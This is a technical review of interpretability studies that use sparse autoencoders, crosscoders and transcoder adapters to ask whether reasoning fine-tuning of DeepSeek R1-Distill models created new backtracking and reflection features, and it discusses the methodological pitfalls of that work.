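Steering the R1-Distill model can't show whether fine-tuning created a feature. For that, Galichin and colleagues trained SAEs on the four combinations of model and text described earlier. They did not start each one from scratch:

1. They trained an SAE on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on web text from SlimPajama.
2. They continued training one copy on the same base with R1's traces, and another copy on the R1-Distill model with web text.
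3. They continued training both copies on the R1-Distill model with R1's traces.

Each continuation used 30% as many tokens as training from scratch. After each stage, the researchers looked for the features they had selected from their original SAE using ReasonScore. They counted a feature as present if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with any direction in the new dictionary.

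| Latest training of the SAE | Of the top 200 | Of the 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Base, web text | 6% | 0% |
| R1-Distill model, web text | 9% | 0% |
| Base, R1's traces | 17% | 4% |
| R1-Distill model, R1's traces (text changed first) | 78% | 60% |
| R1-Distill model, R1's traces (model changed first) | 73% | 51% |

They conclude that the features emerge only after reasoning fine-tuning, and that neither the reasoning text nor the reasoning model is sufficient alone.

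The 46 features came from the R1-Distill model, so that model certainly has them, yet an SAE trained on its web-text activations contains none of them (0%). An SAE only learns directions that help it reconstruct its training activations, and web text rarely requires R1's kind of deliberation. A feature can therefore be present in the network but missing from the SAE's dictionary, so the 0% for the base model on web text is very weak evidence that the base lacks these features.

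The base model on R1's traces is a more informative case. About 2 of the 46 features turned up there, compared with about 28 once the SAE was trained on the R1-Distill model. Even in that final stage, the method missed 40% of features that were known to exist. But if the base model had all 46 and the method missed them at the same rate, it would still have found about 28, so imperfect recovery alone can't explain why it found only about 2.

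However, the method could miss more features in the base model than in the R1-Distill model. The cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. The backtracking vectors that Ward and colleagues took from the two models, at a different layer, have a similarity of 0.74 and would barely count as the same. If fine-tuning had rotated that direction slightly further, it would have counted as absent from the base model, even though it might still have worked for steering. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that rotation could hide features in this way.

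A feature could also be split up in the base's dictionary. Suppose a direction in the R1-Distill model is an equal mixture of three base directions at right angles to one another:

*u* = (*b*₁ + *b*₂ + *b*₃) / √3.

The cosine similarity between *u* and each of the three features is 1/√3, or about 0.58, so the test would count *u* as absent. But the base's dictionary can represent *u* exactly by activating all three features together.

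The SAEs also received different amounts of training. The base model's SAE had one round of continued training on R1's traces, while the SAEs in the final stage had two. Training the base model's SAE for a second round on the same traces would show whether more features appear with training alone. Galichin and colleagues attribute the missing 40% to continuing an SAE instead of training a new one, and the same explanation would apply to the base model.

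The comparison also needs randomly chosen features from the original SAE as a control, because large SAEs that start from different random values can learn quite different dictionaries from identical activations. If only a few per cent of the control features had a match in the base, finding 6% of the top 200 there would be unremarkable. If 70% had a match, the low figures for the selected features would be strong evidence that fine-tuning created something new.

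In a separate comparison between layers of the R1-Distill model, Galichin and colleagues did include random features, and they compared activations instead of directions. They paired each feature *i* at layer 19 with a feature *j* at another layer and computed, over 10 million tokens,

similarity = Σ *f*ᵢ*f*ⱼ / √(Σ *f*ᵢ² · Σ *f*ⱼ²).

The similarity is close to 1 when both features are active on the same tokens in the same proportions. At layer 15, 39.5% of the selected features had a partner with a similarity above 0.7, compared with 24.0% of random features. Comparing the base and R1-Distill models with this measure would largely solve the rotation problem, because a rotated feature would still match if it responded to the same tokens.

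The four-stage result is good evidence that fine-tuning changed how layer 19 represents R1's traces around the ten words, but weaker evidence that the base model has no features for uncertainty or reflection. It also doesn't contradict the result from Ward and colleagues, who worked at layer 10 with tokens well before backtracking starts. A base model could represent that something in a passage looks wrong and still lack the features a fine-tuned model uses while writing "Wait, maybe".

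### Do the features respond to reasoning or to words?

Even if the features are new, they may not represent reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* that SAEs inherently tend to pick up words that accompany reasoning instead of the reasoning itself.

They model the activation during a reasoning trace as

*h* = *a v*₁ + *b g*.

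Here *v*₁ is a fixed direction for a recurring cue such as "wait", and *g* is everything else about the reasoning, which varies from passage to passage and spreads over *n* other directions. An SAE's training loss includes a penalty λ for each unit of activation. In this idealised setting, the penalty shrinks the size of every coordinate by λ/2, or to zero if it is smaller than λ/2.

Take *a* = *b* = 1, *n* = 100 and λ = 0.4. The cue has a single coordinate of 1, which shrinks to 0.8. The rest of the reasoning is just as strong in total, but each of its 100 coordinates has a typical size of only 0.1, so most of them fall below the cut-off of 0.2 and vanish. The bound derived by Ma and colleagues is

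retained energy ≤ *b*² √(2/π) · e^(−*u*²/2) / *u*, with *u* = λ√*n* / (2*b*).

With these numbers, *u* = 2, so the SAE retains at most 5.4% of the energy (squared length) of the varying part, compared with 64% for the cue. The paper proves a similar result for SAEs that keep only a fixed number of the largest activations.

The argument depends on reasoning being spread over many directions. If backtracking depends partly on one stable direction, as the steering results suggest, the SAE would preserve that direction as easily as it preserves a cue. Ma and colleagues present the model as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of how SAEs train.

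### Inserting words into ordinary text

The experiments cover 22 configurations, each a combination of model, layer, reasoning dataset and method of ranking features. Two use an R1-Distill model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, at layer 19 with the SAE from Galichin and colleagues. Most of the others use Google's Gemma models.

Ma and colleagues selected their own features instead of starting from the 46. They took 1,000 passages of reasoning and 1,000 of general text, each cut to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's maximum activation in each passage. They then ranked the features by Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation, and kept the top 100. They do not report how many of the 46 are among these. Their results therefore apply to the same dictionary and general approach, but not necessarily to the features that Galichin's team selected.

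For each candidate, they found the tokens that activated it most strongly and inserted a few of them into general text. They tried eight insertion methods, such as putting three tokens at the start or replacing random words, and kept the one with the largest effect. The table shows how many of the top 100 features fell into each class in R1-Distill-Llama-8B and in its base model. The reasoning text came from either s1K-1.1, a set of hard mathematics problems with detailed traces, or General Inquiry, a set of questions on many subjects.

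| Model | Reasoning text | Large effect (*d* ≥ 0.8) | Medium (0.5–0.8) | Small (0.2–0.5) | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | s1K-1.1 | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | General Inquiry | 25 | 14 | 20 | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | s1K-1.1 | 37 | 18 | 28 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | General Inquiry | 26 | 17 | 24 | 33 |

In the R1-Distill model, inserted tokens activated 77% of the candidates from one dataset and 59% from the other. In their abstract, Ma and colleagues report a range of 45% to 90%, which covers the 14 main configurations. The eight configurations in the appendices range from 43% to 96%.

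These totals include small effects. If activations followed a normal distribution, a *d* of 0.2 would mean that a passage with inserted tokens activates the feature more strongly than one without them about 56% of the time, where 50% is chance. A *d* of 0.8 would raise this to 71%. If only large effects are counted, the share of word-driven features in the R1-Distill model falls to 46% and 25%.

The base model's top 100 features separate reasoning from general text somewhat better than the R1-Distill model's do, with an average *d* of 0.85 and 1.02 on the two datasets, compared with 0.68 and 0.78. The SAEs differ in layer, size and training text, so the gap may mean little. But this method finds 100 apparent reasoning features even in a model without DeepSeek's reasoning training, so finding such features in an R1-Distill model is not evidence that distillation produced them.

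A response to inserted words also doesn't prove that a feature represents only words. A feature for doubt could reasonably activate when someone puts "wait", "maybe" and "however" at the start of a web page, because the page now sounds doubtful. A feature that depends on the link between a late check and a much earlier step would have nothing to respond to in a 64-token passage.

### Rewriting passages to fool the features

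Some features barely responded to inserted words. Ma and colleagues tested up to 20 of these per configuration with Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google. Gemini proposed what a feature detects and then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

- text without reasoning that activates the feature to more than half its maximum on reasoning text;
- paraphrases of the feature's strongest reasoning passages that keep the meaning but leave the activation below 5% of that maximum.

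Gemini then judged whether each feature represented reasoning, and it classified none as reasoning features in this or any other configuration. Of the 40 features it examined for the R1-Distill model, it rejected 33 with high confidence. On s1K-1.1 it rejected only 14 of 20 with high confidence, the lowest share among the main configurations.

The published counterexamples come from Gemma-3-4B-Instruct. One feature activates when a passage plans its next steps in the first person. It activates on bookshelf assembly instructions that begin "I first need to determine which board is the bottom piece", but not on an impersonal account of a division problem. This is good evidence that the feature tracks a style of narration.

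But assembling a bookshelf arguably involves some reasoning, and some of the paraphrases remove more than style. In one of the feature's strongest passages, the writer divides 17 candies by 2, gets 8.5, notices that nobody can hand out half a candy, and reconsiders. The paraphrase drops the rejected answer and goes straight to 8 with 1 left over, so a feature for reconsidering should not activate there. To test backtracking features, the paraphrases would have to keep every abandoned attempt and change only the wording.

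The test by Ma and colleagues is therefore more decisive against the claim that a feature represents reasoning in general than against narrower claims, such as that a feature represents doubt about a recent result. They also note that the test does not rule out features that mix words with reasoning, or reasoning spread over many features.

### The word-banning experiment

The version that Galichin and colleagues published in March 2026 does not discuss this criticism, but its extended version tests a closely related worry, that the ten words are only surface markers. Galichin and colleagues stopped the R1-Distill model from writing any of the ten words in its reasoning trace, and separately banned ten random sets of ten words.

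| Banned words | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | Thousands of tokens on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 93.2 | 50.0 | 12.4 |
| The ten reasoning words | 20.0 | 86.6 | 41.9 | 9.1 |
| Random words (average) | 48.6 | 89.4 | 48.5 | 13.3 |

With the ban, the model solved 6 AIME problems instead of 16, a much larger change than any of the steering gains. The banned words clearly affect this model's performance. Some of the loss may come from awkward phrasing, since the ban covers everyday connectives such as "therefore" and "however", but random bans did far less damage.

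This is compatible with the argument of Ma and colleagues, who accept that words and reasoning are linked. Once a model has written "Wait", the most likely continuation is a reconsideration, so a feature that only promotes the word could still improve answers. The dependence may also be specific to models that learned from R1's text. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, for example, almost never writes "wait" but has a similar MATH-500 score to R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

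A more direct test would compare passages in which "wait" introduces a real change of approach with passages in which it introduces a check that confirms the result. A feature that only detects the word would respond equally to both. Any of the 46 features that consistently responded differently to the two, on problems that researchers hadn't used to select it, would be a much better candidate for a backtracking feature.

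Another option is to extract features from whole reasoning steps instead of individual tokens. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) describes an SAE that produces one set of features for each step, given the text before it. Simple classifiers could predict from these features whether a step was correct, whether it followed logically and how long it was. Step-level features depend less on individual words, but they can still reflect a step's phrasing, so they would need the same paraphrase tests.

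### SAEs that others can use

Researchers can start this comparison with existing SAEs. Ma and colleagues used one trained on R1-Distill-Llama-8B and, for the base model, one from Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. In 2025 Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, released SAEs for R1 itself. These show how the teacher represents its own traces, but R1's residual stream differs from those of the six distilled models, so the SAEs' feature directions can't be inserted into them.

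The two Llama SAEs aren't matched either. The one for the R1-Distill model has 65,536 features and was trained partly on R1's traces, while the one Ma's team used for the base model has 32,768. Feature numbers don't correspond between them, so feature 4395 in one is unrelated to feature 4395 in the other.

A first experiment that needs little compute is to run the same traces through both models and apply the R1-Distill model's SAE to the layer 19 activations of each. If feature 4395 is active on the same tokens in both models, the base model already carries a similar signal. If it is active only in the R1-Distill model, the signal may be new, or its direction may have rotated too far for the SAE to detect it in the base model. A large reconstruction error on the base model would mean that the SAE fits it too poorly for an inactive feature to be informative. A crosscoder avoids having to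 match two dictionaries because it learns a direction for each feature in each model from the start.

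## Training one dictionary on both models

A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary trained on the activations of two models at once. Each feature has a single activation on each token but two directions, one per model, so researchers don't have to match features between separate SAEs the way Galichin and colleagues did. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the method in 2024, and Baek and Tegmark applied it to three Qwen pairs in March 2025.

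### One activation, two directions

Both models process the same tokens. Let *h*(B) and *h*(D) be the residual streams of the base and the R1-Distill model at one position. The crosscoder first computes a shared list of feature activations,

*f* = ReLU(*W*(B)*h*(B) + *W*(D)*h*(D) + *b*),

and then uses it to reconstruct each model's activations separately:

*ĥ*(B) = Σ *f*ₖ*d*ₖ(B) + *c*(B), *ĥ*(D) = Σ *f*ₖ*d*ₖ(D) + *c*(D).

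Here *d*ₖ(B) and *d*ₖ(D) are the two directions of feature *k*, while *b*, *c*(B) and *c*(D) are constants learned in training. Training minimises

‖*h*(B) − *ĥ*(B)‖² + ‖*h*(D) − *ĥ*(D)‖² + λ Σ *f*ₖ(‖*d*ₖ(B)‖ + ‖*d*ₖ(D)‖).

The first two terms penalise poor reconstruction, and the third keeps most features inactive. It includes the lengths of the directions because otherwise halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

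Suppose a feature helps to reconstruct only the R1-Distill model. Its direction in the base then adds to the penalty without reducing the error, so training shrinks it towards zero. Researchers therefore use the relative lengths of the two directions to sort features. Baek and Tegmark compute

*r* = ‖*d*(D)‖₁ / ‖*d*(B)‖₁, normalised value = *r* / (1 + *r*),

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. If a feature's direction has a norm of 0.2 in the base and 1.8 in the R1-Distill model, *r* is 9 and the normalised value is 0.9. A value near 0 marks a base-only feature, 0.5 a shared one and a value near 1 a distilled-only one.

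Values from different papers aren't always comparable. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) divide the difference between the norms by the larger norm, so the same feature scores ½[1 + (1.8 − 0.2)/1.8] ≈ 0.94. They treat features with scores of 0.9 or more as exclusive to the fine-tuned model. A feature scores 0.9 when one direction is five times as long as the other, which would give 0.83 on Baek and Tegmark's scale.

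Neither formula accounts for the angle between a feature's two directions. If the directions had the same length but were at right angles, the feature would score exactly 0.5, even though fine-tuning had completely changed how the model represents it. The cosine similarity between the directions would reveal the change.

### Three Qwen pairs

Baek and Tegmark trained one crosscoder for each of the 1.5B, 7B and 14B pairs, on the residual stream entering the middle layer. Each crosscoder had 32,768 features and learned from 400 million tokens, half from R1's traces and half from general text. Most features had a normalised value near 0.5, and the number of features fell roughly exponentially towards both ends. By this measure, the two models in each pair still shared most features after distillation.

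GPT-4o-mini labelled the 100 features closest to each end. It labelled some on the distilled side as self-reflection and checking computations. The self-reflection feature activates on a passage that works out where the altitudes of a triangle meet and then continues with "Wait". The checking feature activates where a trace works through a program by hand on the string 00110011. Another example for the checking feature also contains "Wait", so the objection that such features may track words instead of reasoning applies here too.

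The mix of mathematical and general bases is one possible reason why the 14B pair had the highest average value, but the crosscoder method could also have contributed in two ways. Minder and colleagues found that their chat model's activations were larger overall than their base model's, which moved the whole distribution towards the chat side. A similar difference in scale could raise the 14B average without any new features. Another possible reason is that the dictionary was the same size for every pair, although the residual stream has 1,536 dimensions in the 1.5B models and 5,120 in the 14B ones, so the 14B crosscoder had far fewer features per dimension.

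Baek and Tegmark also compared how the models arrange related words, without using the crosscoder. If a model represents "man is to woman as king is to queen" neatly, the four activations form a parallelogram, and

‖*E*₁ − *E*₂ − *E*₃ + *E*₄‖ / √(‖*E*₁‖² + ‖*E*₂‖² + ‖*E*₃‖² + ‖*E*₄‖²)

is close to zero. The 1.5B base generally did better than its R1-Distill model, while at 14B the R1-Distill model did better on every type of word relation they tested. This could be an effect of size or, again, of the different kind of base at 14B.

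### Deleting features and steering with them

Baek and Tegmark tested whether the features affect the output. They chose words typical of four kinds of reasoning: "wait" for self-reflection, "therefore" and "thus" for deduction, "alternatively" for considering alternatives, and "but" and "however" for contrast. For each kind, they took the features that were active on those words most often and had a normalised value above 0.5. They set these features to zero and measured the change in the word's logit, the score the network converts into a probability. The logits fell substantially in the R1-Distill model but hardly changed in the base model.

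The selection rule accounts for part of this contrast. Setting feature *k* to zero subtracts *f*ₖ*d*ₖ(B) from the base's activations and *f*ₖ*d*ₖ(D) from the R1-Distill model's. For the feature with norms of 0.2 and 1.8, the vector subtracted from the R1-Distill model is nine times as long, so a larger effect there is unsurprising. Baek and Tegmark don't report a comparison using features just above 0.5, which would be fairer because both models lose about the same amount. They also don't report subtracting vectors of equal length from both models, which would be fairer still.

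They also steered the R1-Distill model with single features. When asked for 5 − 1, the unsteered model subtracted, checked the result by addition and stopped. Adding one feature made it work through the problem with coins, a number line, fingers and apples, repeatedly express doubt, and at one point count down to 1 instead of 4. Adding a different feature shortened its reasoning. When asked for the next number after 16, 32 and 48, the unsteered model found 64 and then discussed multiplication and a general formula, while the steered model noted the constant difference and answered.

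Each effect comes with one printed example and no accuracy figures. In both examples, the style changes along with the length. The short trace about 5 − 1 opens with "To determine", and the long one with "Okay, so I need to figure out". In the sequence problem, steering replaces "Okay" and "Hmm" with "First, I'll analyze". As with the features that Galichin and colleagues steered, steering could affect the model's re-checking or only how chatty it is.

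Some base-only features were also active in reasoning passages. Baek and Tegmark believe these respond only to the word "wait", partly because steering with them did not make the base model correct itself more. But failed steering is weak evidence about what a feature represents, because a base model can represent something that its later layers don't use, as the experiments of Ward and colleagues suggest.

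### Features that promote or suppress "wait"

In October 2025, Troitskii and colleagues used a crosscoder on the Llama 8B pair, again with 32,768 features, on the residual stream after layer 15. Instead of starting with the relative norms, they ranked every feature by its effect on the next token. They cut the traces just before a "wait" and defined *M* as the total probability that the R1-Distill model gave to all forms of the word at that point. The score of feature *k* is

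*s*ₖ = *f*ₖ · (*d*ₖ(D) · ∂*M*/∂*h*).

This score is a linear estimate of how much the probability would fall if the feature were set to zero. If a feature has an activation of 2 and each unit of activation raises the probability of "wait" by 0.03, its score is 0.06. Venhoff and colleagues also used a linear estimate, attribution patching, to choose layers.

They kept the 50 features with the highest average scores, which promote "wait", and the 50 with the lowest, which suppress it. Both groups contained many features shared by the two models. None of the promoters was base-only, and the suppressors included more distilled-only features than the promoters did.

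The promoters mostly responded to "wait" and "But" in passages where the model backtracks. Adding one of them often made the model write "wait" over and over, and subtracting it made the word disappear. Troitskii and colleagues' best guess is that many of these features help produce the word itself. When they inserted the features into an unrelated prompt that asks the model to repeat a pattern, the promoters again produced "Wait" and similar words.

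Steering with suppressors gave more varied results. One suppressor was active on full stops at the end of a line of reasoning, and another on final answers to mathematics problems. Steering with these features could make the model return to its initial approach or finish with an answer. How the features were selected probably explains much of this variety. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so a feature can suppress "wait" by promoting any other token. It could therefore lead the model to finish the answer, start again or carry on with the calculation, whereas a promoter has to lead towards one word.

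These descriptions rest largely on one prompt, which asks for three prime numbers that add up to 100. Troitskii and colleagues continued the model's trace with each of the 100 features at ten strengths. At the highest strength, the added vector was one and a half times as long as the activation. Some continuations are barely coherent, including one that repeats "I don't know" in almost every clause, so "uncertainty" may not be an accurate label for such text.

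They then tested four features on 100 MATH-500 problems, chosen because the unsteered responses contained "wait". They steered only the first 100 tokens of each response, since steering throughout made the text worse. Without steering, the model solved 81 of the problems.

| Feature | Group | Accuracy (%) | Change in median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 188 | Suppressor | 84 | +28% |
| 744 | Suppressor | 81 | +39% |
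| 25929 | Suppressor | 79 | +21% |
| 31748 | Promoter | 61 | +45% |

All four features made the responses longer, and none clearly made them more accurate. With 100 problems, a score near 81% has a standard error of about 4 points, so the three suppressors had no detectable effect on accuracy. The promoter's 20-point drop is too large to be chance. But the experiment did not include a random vector of the same magnitude for comparison, so the drop may come from the size of the intervention and not from anything specific to feature 31748.

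### How a shared feature can look exclusive

Both crosscoders used the loss above, whose sparsity penalty can make a feature look exclusive to one model when both models have it. Minder and colleagues identified two ways this happens.

They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 0.6 to the R1-Distill model's activations and one of length 0.2 to the base model's, on the same tokens. As in Ma and colleagues' model of an SAE, the penalty shortens each contribution by λ/2, or to zero if it is shorter than that. With λ = 0.4, the reconstructed lengths are 0.4 in the R1-Distill model and 0 in the base model, so the crosscoder gives a normalised value of 1 when the true value is 0.75. The base model's activations still contain the concept, but its contribution is now part of the reconstruction error.

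In the second, latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a shared concept into two features. Suppose both models represent the concept with a direction of length 1, and it is active at strength 2. One shared feature has a sparsity penalty of 2λ(1 + 1) = 4λ. A base-only feature and a distilled-only feature, both active at strength 2, have a combined penalty of 2λ + 2λ = 4λ and reconstruct the activations equally well. The loss is the same in both cases, so training does not favor the shared feature.

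The dictionary is more likely to split a concept into a separate direction for each model when the models use it in overlapping but different places. This is plausible for backtracking in an R1-Distill pair, if the base model represents some reason for doubt and fine-tuning changes when the model acts on it. In a crosscoder for Google's Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of a base-only and a chat-only direction with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two directions were active mainly in different contexts, so the two models seemed to represent some concepts identically but use them differently.

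The base-only features that Baek and Tegmark found in reasoning passages could have arisen this way. A base-only feature for "wait" and a distilled-only feature for "wait" might be a single shared feature that was split in two. Comparing the base direction of the first with the distilled direction of the second would be a quick way to test this.

### Testing for false exclusivity

Minder and colleagues' test, latent scaling, takes a feature that looks exclusive to the fine-tuned model and measures how much of its direction is present in the base. For each model, it finds the multiple β of the feature that best fits a set of target vectors *y*:

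β = Σ *f*(*x*)(*d* · *y*(*x*)) / (‖*d*‖² Σ *f*(*x*)²),

where both sums run over the tokens *x* and *d* is the feature's direction in the fine-tuned model. The result is the ratio

ν = β(base) / β(fine-tuned).

Suppose the feature is active at the same strength on 100 tokens. If the fine-tuned model's activations contain the concept on all 100 and the base model's contain it at the same strength on 60, then ν is 0.6. A ν near 0 means the direction is absent from the base model, and a ν near 1 means it is equally present in both.

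Which of the two faults a high ratio indicates depends on *y*. If *y* is what remains of the activations after subtracting every other feature's contribution, the fault is shrinkage. If *y* is the crosscoder's reconstruction, the fault is decoupling, because other features supply the same direction in the base model. Minder and colleagues count a feature as specific to the fine-tuned model if the first ratio is below 0.2 and the second is below 0.5.

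The test checks only one direction, *d*. If the base model represents the same concept with equal strength along a direction whose cosine similarity to *d* is 0.3, the ratio will be about 0.3. A concept the base model already had can therefore appear new if fine-tuning rotated its direction a long way.

They also replaced the sparsity penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations in each batch, after weighting each by the lengths of its directions, and sets the rest to zero. This removes the direct pressure to shrink a useful direction. It also removes the tie behind decoupling, because splitting a shared feature now uses two places in the batch instead of one.

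The table shows how many features looked exclusive to the fine-tuned model under each method, and what share of those features had a ratio above 0.6. Minder and colleagues count the features above 0.6 as falsely exclusive.

| Starting model → fine-tuned model | Exclusive with the penalty | False | Exclusive with BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B → its chat version | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
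| Llama-3.1-8B → its chat version | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B → its chat version | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B → Nemotron | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

In another experiment on Gemma, Minder and colleagues added chat features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how closely the output matched the chat model's own predictions. For the early tokens of a response, adding the half of the BatchTopK features whose norms were most skewed toward the chat model closed 50% of the gap to those predictions, while adding the other half closed 6%. In the crosscoder with the penalty, ranking features by norm did not identify the ones that mattered.

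BatchTopK is also biased, in favor of shared features. It ranks a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, above one that reduces the error by 1.0 in a single model. The dictionary may therefore miss some features that really are exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken instead reserve part of the dictionary for each model. A reserved feature has no direction in the other model by design, so its presence isn't evidence that the other model lacks the concept, and it needs the same test.

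Long traces pose a separate problem for both kinds of crosscoder. Adding all of the dictionary's features closed 78% of the gap for the early tokens of Gemma's responses but only 59% over whole responses. Over whole responses, the crosscoder's reconstruction error was at least as informative as its reconstruction. R1-Distill traces run to thousands of tokens, and much of what distinguishes them from the base model's text comes long after the opening.

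### Which claims have had this test

Baek and Tegmark's distilled-only features for self-reflection and checking come from crosscoders trained with the penalty. Their paper came out about a month before the test, and they report no equivalent one. Their deletion experiment can't replace it, because both faults leave part of the concept in the base model, where setting the feature to zero doesn't affect it.

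Troitskii and colleagues cite the problem and ask readers to take their sorting into base-only, shared and distilled-only features "with a grain of salt", but they don't report ratios for their 100 features. The problem could undermine their claim that reasoning training allocated many new features to suppressing "wait". It affects their other results less, because they chose the features by their effect on "wait" and steered only the R1-Distill model.

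The R1-Distill model in the table's Nemotron row is the starting point, since Nvidia made Nemotron by giving R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B a long course of reinforcement learning. BatchTopK found no exclusive features, which suggests that this further training mostly reused what distillation had left in the network, or that any new features were too weak to be included in the dictionary. This result doesn't show what DeepSeek's fine-tuning added to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The closest comparison with a base model is the Llama-3.1-8B row, where about half of the apparently new features were false. That row concerns Meta's chat tuning, so the 50% can't be applied to the R1-Distill pair.

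In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026), Shi, Han and colleagues applied Baek and Tegmark's method to models with known training data. They chose not to use existing distilled models and instead trained two versions each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same data, one by supervised fine-tuning and one by reinforcement learning. The supervised versions had many features with a normalised value above 0.8 and a noticeable number near 0, while the reinforcement-learning versions had few in either range.

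Shi and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning introduces many specialised features and discards many old ones. They found the same contrast with reinforcement learning when they trained one crosscoder on the base model and both fine-tuned versions. This fits Venhoff and colleagues' finding that steering recovers much less of the gap for distilled models than for models trained by reinforcement learning. But the crosscoders used the same kind of penalty, and decoupling would also produce surplus features that look new alongside others that look discarded. Supervised fine-tuning probably also moves the activations further than reinforcement learning does, which would make both faults worse.

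The supervised models had also lost some abilities. The one trained from Qwen2.5-7B rose from 40.0% to 69.2% on MATH-500 but fell from 77.6% to 30.1% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Some of its exclusive features may therefore reflect that loss or a new answer format rather than reasoning.

For the Llama 8B pair, the missing check would take little work, because Troitskii and colleagues have released their crosscoder's weights. A researcher could run both models over held-out traces and compute the two ratios for each distilled-only feature among the 100. A low ratio still wouldn't prove that fine-tuning had created the concept, because, as Minder and colleagues point out, a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the fine-tuned model now uses in new places. Searching for the same direction in the base model's activations on other text,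 such as human solutions that contain mistakes, would help distinguish the two.

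## Isolating the weight changes that produce hesitation

A crosscoder can show that two models represent something differently, but not which weights cause the difference. In February 2026, Hu and colleagues compared R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with its true base, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, to find what DeepSeek's fine-tuning had changed in the MLPs. They used transcoder adapters, sparse layers that each run beside a base MLP and supply the difference between its output and the fine-tuned MLP's output.

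### Learning the difference between two MLPs

If *x* is the vector entering the MLP at some layer, the adapter computes

*a* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ), *T*(*x*) = *Va* + *c*,

and training aims for

base MLP(*x*) + *T*(*x*) ≈ distilled MLP(*x*).

Each entry of *a* is a feature. A row of *W*ₑ determines when the feature is active, and a column of *V* is the direction it adds to the residual stream. Suppose the base MLP outputs (1, 2) at some position and the distilled one outputs (1, 5). The adapter has to add (0, 3), which it can do with a feature whose direction is (0, 1) and whose activation is 3. Where the two MLPs agree, the adapter has nothing to add. An adapter feature therefore always represents a change in computation, though the input that activates it can be something the base model already represents. A crosscoder feature, by contrast, may only look exclusive to one model.

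Hu and colleagues trained 8,192 features at each of the 28 layers, or 229,376 in total. Everything outside the MLPs, including attention and the embeddings, came from the R1-Distill model, and training changed only the adapters. It minimised several quantities together:

- the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the adapter model and those of the R1-Distill model;
- the squared distance between their residual streams at every layer, relative to the length of the R1-Distill model's stream;
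- two bridging losses, described below;
- a penalty on active features, as in an SAE.

To compute a bridging loss, Hu and colleagues fed the residual stream from one model into the remaining layers of the other, then measured how far the resulting next-token prediction was from the R1-Distill model's. They did this in both directions, choosing the layer at random each time. Bridging losses are useful because errors of the same size in the residual stream can affect the prediction differently. For example, if the stream had two numbers and later layers read only the second, an error of 0.5 would matter only in the second. When they left out the bridging losses, the residual streams still matched closely, but mixing layers from the two models gave much worse predictions.

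They trained five adapters, which average from 0.1 to 10 active features per layer on each token. Most of their analysis uses the adapter that averages 1.4, or about 39 active features per token across the whole network. A transcoder that has to reproduce an entire MLP typically needs 20 to 200 active features per layer.

### What the rest of the network can do alone

We need to know how much of the change lies in the MLPs before interpreting any features. Part of the answer comes from the hybrid model, which is R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with the base model's MLPs restored. It keeps every change that fine-tuning made to attention, the embeddings and the normalisation layers. The table gives the share of positions at which each model's most likely next token differs from R1-Distill's, over 5 million tokens of text generated by R1-Distill.

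| Model | Different top prediction (%) |
|---|---|
| Base | 39.2 |
| Hybrid with base MLPs | 28.5 |
| Hybrid plus sparsest adapter | 13.6 |
| Hybrid plus densest adapter | 9.2 |
| Hybrid with directly tuned MLPs | 8.5 |

The changes outside the MLPs remove about a quarter of the base model's disagreements. The densest adapter removes about two thirds of the rest, nearly as much as tuning all the MLP weights on the same text. QwQ-32B, not R1, generated that text, so the last row gives a rough limit on what any adapter could achieve with it. The sparse adapters come close to that limit.

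The adapters typically recover 50% to 90% of the benchmark accuracy gained through fine-tuning, and responses generated with them are about as long as the R1-Distill model's. The hybrid without an adapter averages 29.4% over four benchmarks and shows little sign of reasoning at length. It scores 21.2% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

A network assembled from two others can also fail because its parts don't work together. Hu and colleagues cut off a response when a short repeated phrase came to dominate a stretch of 200 tokens. This happened in 31.6% of the hybrid's responses and 0.2% of the R1-Distill model's. They measured length only up to the cut, so some of the hybrid's short responses are loops. Retuning the normalisation layers on a million tokens raised the hybrid's average score only to 29.9%, which rules out one simple kind of mismatch. The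 hybrid still shows that the new attention weights are not enough with the old MLPs, but it is weaker evidence about how much those weights contribute in the network that DeepSeek trained.

### Mostly mathematics and ordinary language

Hu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini classify 7,000 of the features, 250 from each layer. For each feature, they gave it up to ten passages where the feature was most active and the tokens the feature promotes. It classified about 48% of the features as general language, 37% as technical content in mathematics, science or code, and 8.6% as reasoning. Most of the rest had no clear pattern.

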